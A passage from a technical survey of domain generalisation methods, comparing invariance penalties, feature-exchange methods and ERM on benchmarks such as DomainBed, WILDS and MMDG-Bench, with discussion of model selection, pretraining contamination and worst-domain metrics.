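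On PACS, their smoothness penalty raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 83.3% for CDANN and from 72.6% to 76.0% for IRM. It also raised ERM, which has no invariance penalty, from 77.7% to 79.7%, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on having one. But smoothing can't replace removing a shortcut. On the coloured digits with reversed colours, it raised CDANN only from 27.1% to 30.6%, still worse than guessing. Too much smoothing lowered accuracy on PACS, as too much invariance did in MESSI's sweep.

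### What the number of domains guarantees

Generalisation bounds approach the number of domains differently. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, treat domains as random draws from a larger population, just as ordinary learning theory treats examples. With K source domains, n examples in each and a loss between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ:

$$R_{\text{new}}\le \hat R+2\mathcal R_{nK}+2\mathcal R_K+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2nK}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2K}} .$$

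R_new is the average risk over new domains, and R̂ is the training loss. The two 𝓡 terms are Rademacher complexities, which measure how well models of the chosen type can fit random labels on nK or K examples.

The last term depends only on the number of domains, so more images from the same hospitals cannot reduce it. At 90% confidence it is 2.35 for three domains, 0.99 for 17 and 0.26 for 243. The loss never exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing with three training domains, as in PACS.

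The guarantee for an individual new domain is weaker still. If the bound on average risk is 1%, the corresponding bound for nine new domains out of ten is 31%.

More domains tighten Li and colleagues' bound, whereas in MESSI's theorem they can reduce but never increase the label information kept. The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Li and colleagues bound how far a given class of models' performance on the sampled domains can differ from its performance on new ones. Requiring exact invariance restricts the model further with each added domain, which may raise the training loss R̂ even as the bound's sampling terms shrink.

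Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, bring invariance into the bound itself. They object that earlier theory ignores the geometry of the space of domains. Their bound on the gap between new-domain and training error has a domain-level term of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{K\cdot \mathrm{Inv}^2\cdot c}} .$$

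Here c is a lower bound on the curvature of the feature space, and Inv is large when every possible domain's feature distribution is close to the average one. Suppose a feature has two values that are equally common overall. If the most unusual domain splits 75/25 between them, Inv is 2. If it splits 60/40, Inv is 5. Going from the first split to the second shrinks the term as much as having 6.25 times as many source domains would.

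The bound does not imply that a stronger penalty improves accuracy. Inv covers the unseen domains, so it cannot be measured from source data. The theory also assumes that features relate to labels in the same way in every domain, which rules out features that keep the colour shortcut. Finally, the bound limits the gap rather than the error, so even a constant feature, which carries no information about the label, makes the domain-level term vanish.

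Wang and colleagues varied the number of source domains on PACS, Office-Home and a set of digit datasets. They trained ERM on one, two or three domains, and on six when they added MixStyle blends. The gap usually shrank as they added domains, but it fluctuated when photos were held out on PACS and changed little when clip art was held out on Office-Home. These runs had no invariance penalty, so they don't contradict the decline on the rotated digits. Wang and colleagues also don't appear to have held the total number of images fixed, so it is hard to separate the benefit of more domains from that of more data.

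A developer still has to find the right strength without labels from the new domain. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen features for five of their benchmarks and on raw pixels for rotated digits. On all six, the best regularisation for new domains was stronger than for the domains seen in training. When they chose its strength by leaving out one source domain at a time, accuracy was 74.3% on PACS, compared with 70.6% when they used spare images from the training domains. On TerraIncognita the figures were 45.4% and 38.8%. They tuned the size of the classifier's weights, not an invariance penalty, but a developer could choose λ the same way. With only three source domains, though, each trial would train on two, and the best λ for two domains may be too strong for three.

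## Average accuracy on held-out domains in controlled comparisons

The gains reported in separate papers are hard to compare because the papers differ in network, augmentation and tuning, and several use settings chosen by accuracy on the held-out domain. A controlled comparison holds all of these constant and changes only the training method.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed for this purpose. It has seven datasets: the coloured digits, a set of rotated digits, VLCS, PACS, Office-Home, TerraIncognita and DomainNet. The first version, from 2020, compared nine algorithms, and the version published in 2021 compared fourteen. Every algorithm goes through the same procedure:

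1. Hold out one domain and set aside 20% of each source domain for validation.
2. Draw 20 sets of hyperparameters at random and train a network with each. Outside the digit datasets, this is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.
3. Choose one set by a fixed rule and measure the network's accuracy on the held-out domain.
4. Do this for every held-out domain, then repeat the whole study twice with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits.

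The first version required training 45,900 networks. Each repeat includes the hyperparameter search, so the error bars reflect random variation in tuning as well as in training.

DomainBed offers three rules for step 3. *Training-domain validation* picks the network with the highest accuracy on source-domain data withheld from training. *Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* trains without each source domain in turn, picks the hyperparameters that do best on the omitted domains, and retrains on all the sources. *Oracle selection* uses labelled examples from the held-out domain, with one evaluation per set of hyperparameters and no early stopping. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider oracle selection a valid benchmark, but it indicates how much accuracy could improve with better selection.

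With training-domain validation, the first version gave these accuracies, in per cent:

| | Coloured digits | Rotated digits | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 98.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 67.0 |
| CORAL | 51.7 | 98.1 | 77.7 | 86.0 | 68.6 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 67.2 |
| MMD | 51.8 | 98.1 | 76.7 | 85.0 | 67.7 | 49.3 | 39.4 | 66.8 |
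| DANN | 51.5 | 97.9 | 78.7 | 84.6 | 65.4 | 48.4 | 38.4 | 66.4 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 97.9 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 | 47.9 | 35.7 | 66.0 |

CORAL scored 0.2 points higher than ERM, and the other three scored lower. The largest lead over ERM under any selection rule was 0.9 points, for MMD with leave-one-domain-out selection. In the published version, too, none of the fourteen algorithms beat ERM by more than one point.

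Differences on individual datasets are larger but inconsistent. DANN gained 1.3 points on VLCS and lost 2.8 on DomainNet, where IRM lost 5.5. MMD led by 2.1 points on TerraIncognita, with a standard error of 1.4.

### Later results on the same datasets

SagNet joined DomainBed after the first version, and the project's code repository has newer scores for the other methods. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DSP-Reg*, list them beside more recent methods, all with a ResNet-50:

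| | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| CORAL | 86.2 | 78.8 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 64.5 |
| SagNet | 86.3 | 77.8 | 68.1 | 48.6 | 40.3 | 64.2 |
| MMD | 84.7 | 77.5 | 66.3 | 42.2 | 23.4 | 58.8 |
| IRM | 83.5 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 47.6 | 33.9 | 61.6 |
| SAGM (2023) | 86.6 | 80.0 | 70.1 | 48.8 | 45.0 | 66.1 |
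| GGA (2025) | 87.3 | 79.9 | 68.5 | 50.6 | 45.2 | 66.3 |
| DSP-Reg (2026) | 87.5 | 80.1 | 69.4 | 50.7 | 45.6 | 66.7 |

CORAL beats ERM on all five datasets here, by 1.2 points on average. Adding the two datasets of digits would shrink the lead to 0.9 points if the methods tied on them, as they nearly did in 2020. DomainBed's one-point finding is therefore accurate but slightly understates CORAL's advantage.

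MMD's average is low mainly because of its 23.4% accuracy on DomainNet, which has a standard error of 9.5 points. The penalty was probably far too strong in those runs. Yu and colleagues found that MMD's training loss did not fall when they used DomainBed's range of penalty weights. When they divided the range by ten and trained for longer from a ResNet-50 with different pretraining, MMD reached 39.3%.

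DSP-Reg applies the idea of invariance to individual network weights. For each weight, it averages the squared gradient of the loss within each domain, then divides the standard deviation of these averages across domains by their mean to get a coefficient. A weight with averages of 1, 1 and 4 in three domains gets a coefficient of 0.71, while one with 2, 2 and 2 gets zero. The penalty multiplies each weight's squared gradient by its coefficient and sums the results, so it falls mainly on weights that matter more in some domains than in others.

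The older rows match the repository almost exactly, so Han and colleagues probably copied them. A fairer baseline on PACS is their own code without the penalty, which reached 85.5%, compared with 85.8% with every coefficient set to 1 and 87.5% with the full method. This supports the weighting, though the settings they used throughout also scored best in their PACS sweeps.

Most of the improvement since 2021 doesn't require invariance. SAGM looks for *flat minima*, regions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and accounts for 2.8 points of DSP-Reg's 3.4-point lead over ERM. SWAD, a 2021 method by Cha and colleagues, also looks for flat minima, by averaging the network's weights over part of training. Yu and colleagues list it at 72.9% on a similar set of five datasets, compared with 70.9% for CORAL and 69.6% for ERM.

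### Exchange methods under the same protocol

The XDomainMix paper, *Cross-Domain Feature Augmentation for Domain Generalization*, compares several exchange methods on DomainBed's datasets. All use a ResNet-50 and training-domain validation, but the scores have different origins:

| | PACS | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 46.1 | 43.8 | earlier papers |
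| MixStyle | 85.2 | 44.0 | 34.0 | earlier papers |
| DSU | 85.5 | 41.5 | 42.6 | XDomainMix team |
| LISA | 83.1 | 47.2 | 42.3 | XDomainMix team |
| XDomainMix | 86.4 | 48.2 | 44.0 | XDomainMix team |

MixStyle gained three to four points on PACS in its original tests, but here it is slightly below ERM on PACS and almost ten points below it on DomainNet. XDomainMix beats ERM on all three datasets, but only its 0.9-point lead on PACS exceeds the variation between runs. XDomainMix used a learning rate and weight decay tuned with DomainBed's tools. On PACS and TerraIncognita, its feature exchange was active for only the last 2,000 of 5,000 training steps.

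The MixStyle scores very likely come from the SWAD paper, one of three earlier papers that the table's caption cites without matching them to numbers. Of the other two, DomainBed first appeared before MixStyle, and the LISA paper evidently had no results on these datasets, since the XDomainMix team had to run LISA on them itself. The MixStyle row therefore probably reflects tuning by Cha's group, not by MixStyle's inventors or the XDomainMix team.

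MixStyle's settings may have been poorly suited to these datasets. Han and colleagues list the same MixStyle scores and add 60.4% for Office-Home, where Zhou's group reported 65.5% when it introduced the method. The five-point gap suggests a difference in implementation or tuning. The method depends heavily on which layers it alters, so 34.0% on DomainNet is weak evidence of what an exchange at well-chosen layers could achieve there.

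Training length also varies within the DomainNet column. Yu and colleagues report that the training loss on DomainNet has not converged after DomainBed's 5,000 steps, so they follow SWAD in using 15,000. XDomainMix was also trained for 15,000 steps. ERM's 43.8% is 2.9 points above its DomainBed score of 40.9%, so it may come from a longer run too. Against the DomainBed score, XDomainMix would appear to gain 3.1 points instead of 0.2.

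### Why the early gains shrank

The ERM baseline improved by more than most methods had gained over it. In MixStyle's tests with a ResNet-18, ERM scored 79.5% on PACS and MixStyle reached 83.7% at best. DomainBed's ERM, with a ResNet-50 and stronger augmentation, scored 85.7%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that this ERM beat the best published results at the time by one to two points. Those results were 84.5% on PACS, 75.9% on VLCS and 65.5% on Office-Home.

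Larger networks explain much of this. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on Office-Home with plain ERM and obtained 58.5% with a ResNet-18, 65.5% with a ResNet-50 and 73.5% with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Each increase was larger than any invariance method's gain over ERM on that dataset.

Augmentation does some of what exchange methods do. DomainBed's standard recipe crops and flips images, changes their colours at random and turns one in ten grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as *feature removal*, because random recolouring makes colour a less reliable cue for the network. Swapping channel statistics has much the same purpose. In the street-scene experiments described earlier, random colour changes alone gave the ResNet-50 about 70% of the gain it got from colour changes and restyled images together.

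DomainBed also tunes ERM as carefully as the other methods, whereas some earlier papers took their baselines from previous work. Equal tuning may still favour ERM, because 20 random trials cover the settings of a simple method better than they cover the settings of a method with several more. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) used DomainBed's search on GroupDRO, a method that gives more weight to groups with high loss, and got much lower results than an established implementation. They conclude that the search may be far from complete.

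The effect of model selection is easiest to see with the coloured digits separated from the other six datasets. These are average accuracies from DomainBed's first version, in per cent:

| Selection rule | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits | ERM, other six | IRM, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0 | 51.8 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 |
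| Oracle | 58.5 | 70.2 | 70.7 | 69.0 |

When models are tuned on the held-out domain (the oracle rule), IRM beats ERM by almost 12 points on the coloured digits, but it trails ERM on the other datasets under every selection rule. Testing mainly on coloured digits and tuning on the held-out domain would therefore show a large gain that does not appear on the other datasets.

Model selection also affects the accuracy of ERM alone. On TerraIncognita, oracle selection raised it from 47.2% to 52.7% with the same training method. Leave-one-domain-out selection usually did worse than training-domain validation in DomainBed, but Li and colleagues found the opposite for linear classifiers on frozen features, so a developer can't assume that either rule is better for a new problem.

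Another possible reason for ERM's strength is that varied source domains already discourage shortcuts. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that ERM approaches an invariant predictor when its training domains differ enough. In their regression example, a label has noise of variance b, and a spurious feature copies the label with further noise that has average variance c over the domains. If the stable cause is also available, least squares on the pooled data gives the spurious feature a weight of

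$$\frac{b}{b+c}.$$

With b = 1 and three domains with added noise of variance 1, 2 and 3, the weight is 0.33. With thirty domains whose variances range from 1 to 30, it falls to 0.06. But thirty identical domains with a variance of 15.5 would give the same weight, so the example shows the effect of a noisier shortcut, not of variety itself.

Their coloured-digit comparison has the same problem. Changing one source domain so that colour agrees with the label 50% of the time instead of 80% makes the domains more different, but it also lowers colour's average agreement from 85% to 70%. Shape is then the better predictor even on the pooled data.

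### Whether held-out domains are still unseen

Leave-one-domain-out testing withholds a domain from fine-tuning but not necessarily from pretraining. Yu and colleagues found that a network with frozen ImageNet features classified PACS photos slightly more accurately than a fine-tuned one. On Office-Home, the frozen ResNet-50 was also more accurate, at 67.9% compared with 65.5% for the fine-tuned network.

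The frozen features did best where the test images resembled ImageNet. Yu and colleagues measured resemblance with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the network features of two sets of images and is smaller when the sets are similar. Freezing raised accuracy by 5% in relative terms on Office-Home's real-world photos, which were at a distance of 57, but lowered it by 40% on PACS sketches, which were at a distance of 210. The labels used in pretraining also matter. When the ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet without labels, using MoCo-v2, fine-tuning beat the frozen network on Office-Home by 57.3% to 43.4%.

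CLIP makes the problem worse because it learns from hundreds of millions of web images in almost every style. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested how much CLIP's accuracy on drawings depends on having seen drawings. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, ambiguous or *renditions*, such as sketches, paintings and graphics. They then trained classifiers on these labels and applied them to a collection of 200 million images, with thresholds strict enough for 98% precision. At least 7.9% of the collection, or 16 million images, were renditions.

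They then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images and tested it on cleaned versions of ImageNet-style and DomainNet test sets. Average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

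Removing the renditions from the training data more than halved accuracy on drawings and paintings while slightly raising it on natural images. The relative drop was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had removed near-copies of test images and found that CLIP still generalised well. However, at least 6.4% of the images in that cleaned set were renditions, so CLIP had still been trained on images in the same style as the test images.

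These experiments test CLIP without fine-tuning on source domains, so they don't rank training methods. They do show that sketches are not an unseen domain for a model pretrained on millions of them. ImageNet is much cleaner, but the same strict classifiers still detect at least 5,000 renditions in it. The test domains are also mixed. In several DomainNet domains, including clip art and real photos, at least 5% of the images belong to the opposite category.

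*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) compared two possible predictors of accuracy after fine-tuning. The similarity between a test image and its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data predicted accuracy only weakly. *Alignment* predicted it much better. Alignment is the cosine similarity, before fine-tuning, between CLIP's representation of the image and its representation of a caption such as "a photo of a dog".

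They used alignment to split the test images of five DomainBed datasets. They discarded images below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the picture often contained the class name in writing. They divided the rest at 0.21. Every method trained on the full source data from the same CLIP model, with the hyperparameters its inventors recommended. Average accuracies, in per cent, were:

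| | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | Unsplit data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| Weight averaging (MPA) | 79.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Training that includes the held-out domain | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

CORAL has no advantage over ERM on either half of the data. Both score below the original CLIP model on the unsplit data, so ordinary fine-tuning lost more useful knowledge than it added. The better methods limit this loss. MPA averages the network's weights over the later part of training, and CLIPood also keeps the weights and outputs close to those of the pretrained model.

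Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretraining more than they learn new, general features. The drop in accuracy on poorly aligned images somewhat overstates this, because those images are also harder. Even with training data from the held-out domain, accuracy is about 15 points lower on poorly aligned images than on well-aligned ones. For CLIPood the gap is about 28 points, which leaves roughly 12 to be explained by poor transfer. The researchers also divided the two groups at the point where the accuracy of existing methods began to rise, which makes a large gap more likely.

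On TerraIncognita's poorly aligned images, CLIP's accuracy rose from 4.5% without fine-tuning to 16.5% after ERM, so fine-tuning can still teach the model something new. Accuracy reached 83.2% when training included the held-out camera location, so most of these animals are recognisable, but no tested method could recognise most of them after training only on the other locations.

### Proposed changes to the protocol

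Yu and colleagues propose two changes to DomainBed. The first is to start training from weights pretrained without labels, or from random weights if the dataset is large enough. The second is to test each trained model on several held-out domains, because one set of hyperparameters is harder to fit to several domains than to one. On one half of NICO++, a dataset whose domains are backgrounds such as grass and water, choosing settings by test accuracy inflated the score by 0.49 points with one test domain and by 0.10 with three.

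Ten algorithms were re-run on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, NICO++ and DomainNet. NICO++ and DomainNet used two test domains at a time. The first column below gives the older scores from supervised pretraining. All figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| | ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | ResNet-50, no labels | ViT-B/16, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.6 | 65.7 | 71.8 |
| CORAL | 70.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 |
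| SagNet | 70.2 | 65.2 | 71.2 |
| MMD | 65.8 | 65.9 | 67.0 |
| IRM | 67.5 | 65.5 | 71.6 |
| SWAD | 72.9 | 69.0 | 73.8 |

SagNet's small lead over ERM disappears under the new protocol. CORAL's lead grows to 2.1 points with the ResNet-50, partly because of a gain of more than five points on Office-Home, but shrinks to 0.1 points with the transformer. SWAD ranks first throughout.

The rankings from training without any pretraining agree better with those from label-free pretraining than with those from supervised pretraining. The rank correlation is 0.58 for the label-free ResNet-50 and 0.60 for the label-free transformer, compared with 0.26 for supervised pretraining. These correlations are rough because they are based on only ten algorithms.

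A developer who wants the most accurate classifier should use the strongest pretrained model available, but a researcher studying whether a penalty or an exchange transfers knowledge from the source domains needs a test that a model can't pass through pretraining alone. For this reason, Teterwak and colleagues propose reporting results on well-aligned and poorly aligned images separately. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question the datasets themselves, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons could label some, and suggest tasks such as medical imaging across hospitals.

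### Noisy labels

Invariance penalties have a clearer advantage on some data with wrong labels. Qiao and Low explain this by counting how many examples a network must memorise. Suppose a stable feature always gives the true label, a spurious feature matches it in a share γ of n training examples, and a share η of the labels is then flipped at random. A network that follows the stable feature has to memorise the ηn flipped labels. One that follows the spurious feature has to memorise more, and the difference is

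$$n\,(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta).$$

With 1,000 cleanly labelled examples and γ = 0.9, a classifier that follows the shortcut must memorise 100 more examples than one that uses the stable feature. Label noise narrows this gap, to 50 examples if a quarter of the labels are wrong. For linear classifiers with many more dimensions than examples, Qiao and Low prove that ERM relies more on the spurious feature once the added difficulty of fitting the stable feature outweighs the memorisation it saves.

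A strong IRM penalty resists memorisation because it makes confident predictions hard to reach. For one positive example with output φ and predicted probability σ(φ), the squared slope that IRM penalises is φ²(1 − σ(φ))². This is zero at φ = 0, peaks near φ = 1.28 (a predicted probability of about 78%), and then falls back towards zero. At φ = 1 with a penalty weight of 10, the penalty pushes the output down more strongly than the classification loss pushes it up, so training lowers the output.

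This also fits the earlier objection that the penalty vanishes once a network has fitted its data perfectly. A perfect fit still exists beyond the peak, but training with a strong penalty may not reach it. After 20,000 steps on coloured digits with 25% label noise, ERM had memorised most of the wrong labels, but IRM and V-REx had not. IRM and V-REx also generalised better than ERM as noise increased, though ERM was competitive when there was almost none.

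Real images showed no such advantage. Qiao and Low flipped labels in four DomainBed datasets and chose models using part of the held-out data. With a quarter of the labels wrong, average accuracies in per cent were:

| | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.5 | 71.9 | 54.9 | 48.5 |
| IRM | 71.0 | 70.3 | 53.9 | 44.4 |
| V-REx | 73.5 | 71.8 | 53.0 | 48.9 |
| Mixup | 75.2 | 71.9 | 57.5 | 51.3 |

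Mixup, which blends pairs of images, matched or beat ERM on every dataset, although it memorised noisy labels on the coloured digits much as ERM did. IRM scored below ERM on all four. Qiao and Low suggest that pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so memorise less, and that real shortcuts may be harder to learn than colour. The strength of the shortcut may also vary too little between source domains for a penalty to detect the difference.

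### Video, sound and text

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces MMDG-Bench, a benchmark for models that combine several kinds of input. It compares nine methods on recognising actions in video, diagnosing faults in motors and judging sentiment in speech. The study ran each method with its default settings and ten randomly chosen ones, and selected among them by training-domain validation. It trained 7,402 networks in total.

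JAT applies DANN's gradient reversal to each type of input and to the combined features. The table compares JAT with ERM and with the best of the eight specialised methods on each task. The action results use video, audio and optical flow, which records motion between frames. All figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| | ERM | JAT | Best specialised method | Trained on the held-out domain |
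|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | 63.0 | 65.9 | 68.1 | 74.5 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | 67.9 | 69.9 | 71.4 | 91.7 |
| Motor faults | 69.9 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment | 65.6 | 66.1 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues describe the gains over ERM as marginal, which is more accurate for the sentiment task than for the motor-fault task. But choosing the best of eight methods after seeing the results exaggerates the gain a developer could expect, and the ranking changes between tasks. For example, the distillation method MBCD does very well on kitchen actions but comes last on motor faults.

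JAT's gains are smaller but more consistent. It beats ERM's average in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.1 points. These comparisons cover four combinations of inputs for each action dataset, plus the two other tasks. This is better than DANN's record on DomainBed, although the ten comparisons are not independent because they share datasets. Every method, including JAT, lost considerable accuracy when an input was corrupted or missing at test time.

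## Worst-domain accuracy under real distribution shift

The comparisons so far used average accuracy. Papers also report "worst-case" figures, but they use that name for at least three different quantities.

### What "worst" refers to

Leave-one-domain-out testing trains a separate model for each held-out domain, so the four PACS scores come from four different models. The lowest score shows which domain is hardest to generalise to from the other three.

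On FMoW, the score is a single model's accuracy in its worst region. The training data includes every region, so the score measures how unevenly the model performs across its training regions.

On Camelyon17, the model trains on three hospitals and the score is its ordinary accuracy at one other hospital. The score is not a minimum over several hospitals, so it counts as a worst case only in the sense that the hospital is new. Another hospital might be easier or harder.

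A method can raise the average and lower the minimum when the worst group is small. Here is an invented example in the style of FMoW, with accuracies in per cent:

| | Share of test images | ERM | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 50% | 60 | 66 |
| Europe | 40% | 60 | 62 |
| Africa | 10% | 40 | 30 |
| All images | | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| Worst region | | 40 | 30 |

The ten-point loss in Africa costs only one point of the average, and the gains elsewhere more than cover it.

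Something similar happens with real methods. *CIV-DG* (2026) resampled Camelyon17 so that an artificial binary attribute was common at some hospitals and rare at others, without changing the diagnoses. Of three established methods, SWAD, which averages network weights, had the highest average accuracy at 92.5%, followed by LISA at 92.2% and DFR, which retrains only the last layer, at 91.9%. The order reversed for accuracy on the worst group, where SWAD had 67.8%, LISA 68.9% and DFR 69.9%. The differences in average accuracy are about as large as the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude only that the methods had nearly equal averages but differed by two points on the worst group. On chest X-rays the two measures did not conflict, and DFR had both the best overall score and the smallest gaps between groups.

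Worst-region accuracy is also noisy because it is a minimum. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% in each of five regions, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of two points. The lowest of the five measurements will be about 47.7% on average, even though no region is worse than any other. Detecting a small difference in worst-region accuracy therefore takes more runs, or larger test groups, than detecting the same difference in average accuracy.

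The choice of source domains can matter as much as the choice of method. Salaudeen and Koyejo raised accuracy on reversed colours from 10% to 53% with their method, TCRI, and also varied the training domains of the coloured digits. When they added a third source in which colour agrees with the label 70% of the time, the baselines' worst-domain accuracy remained far below their median, but the gap nearly closed when colour agreed only 20% of the time in that source.

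The balanced digits show why. With the first addition, colour agrees with the label in 80% of the pooled data and shape in 75%, so ERM relies on colour. With the second, colour agrees only 63% of the time on average, so ERM relies on shape without any added penalty. A worst-case score on this problem therefore partly measures whether the training data already included a domain where the shortcut fails.

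### WILDS

Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field to choose the ten datasets in the WILDS benchmark. The metric depends on the application. The wildlife camera dataset uses macro-F1, because rare species matter most to ecologists. The product review dataset uses the accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile, because a company wants few badly served users.

Besides ERM, they tested CORAL, IRM and Group DRO. The "no shift" column gives ERM's score in a comparison without the shift. All figures are percentages except PovertyMap's, which are correlations.

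| Dataset and task | What the score measures | No shift | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, animal species | macro-F1 at new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17, tumours | accuracy at a new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1, genetic treatment of cells | accuracy on new laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
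| OGB-MolPCBA, molecular properties | average precision on new molecule types | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat, wheat heads | accuracy in new countries | 63.3 | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | accuracy on the worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW, land use | accuracy in the worst region, later years | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
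| PovertyMap, household wealth | lower of urban and rural correlation, new countries | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon, star ratings | accuracy at the tenth percentile of new users | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150, code completion | accuracy on method and class names in new projects | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

On WILDS, IRM scores below ERM on eight of the nine datasets where Koh and colleagues tried it, and CORAL on seven. Group DRO scores below ERM on nine of ten. This agrees with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's earlier results on DomainBed, even though WILDS has far more training domains. For example, one WILDS dataset has more than 200 training cameras, while PACS has three training styles.

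CivilComments is the exception. Its groups are comments that mention a particular identity, such as a religion or gender, and all of them occur in training. Group DRO gives more weight to the worst-performing group and gains 14 points. CORAL and IRM gain about ten points, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their own implementation, which samples rare groups more often during training, so the invariance penalties may have contributed nothing.

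Some of the losses probably have little to do with the idea of invariance. OGB-MolPCBA treats each *scaffold*, a group of molecules with a similar structure, as a domain. It has 437,929 molecules across 120,084 scaffolds, or fewer than four per scaffold on average, so CORAL's covariance estimates are probably mostly noise. But Camelyon17 has plenty of images from its three training hospitals, and equal numbers of tumour and healthy patches, so unequal label proportions can't be the problem. CORAL still lost almost 11 points there, with a standard deviation of nearly eight between runs.

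Results are milder on a molecular benchmark with different splits. In GOOD's *Leaderboard*, which reports ten runs per method, CORAL scores 70.7 and ERM 69.6 when the test molecules have new scaffolds. IRM and V-REx are within a point of ERM. When the shift is in molecule size, DANN leads ERM by 3.2 points in both versions of the test, which is more than 2.5 standard errors. So a marginal penalty can help on real data, although it is hard to tell in advance which shifts it will help with.

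Two design choices in WILDS affect how to interpret the gaps. Koh and colleagues tuned every method on a separate set of shifted data, such as a fourth hospital used for neither training nor testing. This is more information than DomainBed's usual rule allows, but the methods still fell short. Koh and colleagues also left out datasets on which a realistic shift caused only a small drop in performance, including road scenes from new locations and product reviews from later years. WILDS therefore shows that large drops occur in practice, but not how common they are.

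### Does unlabelled data from the new domain help?

A hospital can usually supply unlabelled scans long before anyone labels them, and training on those scans turns the task into domain adaptation. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues extended WILDS in 2021 by adding unlabelled data to eight of its ten datasets. The methods they tried, including ones that match feature distributions, had limited success.

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports the same for tasks with a known shortcut and very little unlabelled target data. The tests included birds on misleading backgrounds (Waterbirds), hair colour in photographs of faces (CelebA) and coloured digits. Most existing methods generalised poorly, and some did worse than ERM. The paper attributes this to a known weakness of marginal matching, which can align the background or the colour instead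 of the object.

The paper's own method trains the classifier to do well across a range of plausible target distributions, rather than matching distributions. The reported improvements over ERM are 38.9% on Waterbirds, 49.5% on CelebA and 6.6% on the coloured digits. The small gain on the digits suggests that even a method designed to handle shortcuts can struggle when the source domains favour the shortcut so strongly.

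### Exchange methods on Camelyon17 and FMoW

WILDS originally had no results for exchange methods. The XDomainMix paper, *Cross-Domain Feature Augmentation for Domain Generalization*, fills part of that gap. The figures are accuracies in per cent, with the variation between runs:

| | Camelyon17, new hospital | FMoW, worst region | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 32.3 ± 1.3 | earlier papers |
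| Group DRO | 68.4 ± 7.3 | 30.8 ± 0.8 | earlier papers |
| Fish | 74.7 ± 7.1 | 34.6 ± 0.2 | earlier papers |
| LISA | 77.1 ± 6.5 | 35.5 ± 0.7 | earlier papers |
| MixStyle | 62.6 ± 6.3 | 32.9 ± 0.5 | XDomainMix team |
| DSU | 69.6 ± 6.3 | 32.5 ± 0.6 | XDomainMix team |
| RSC | 77.0 ± 4.9 | 32.6 ± 0.5 | XDomainMix team |
| XDomainMix | 80.9 ± 3.2 | 35.9 ± 0.8 | XDomainMix team |

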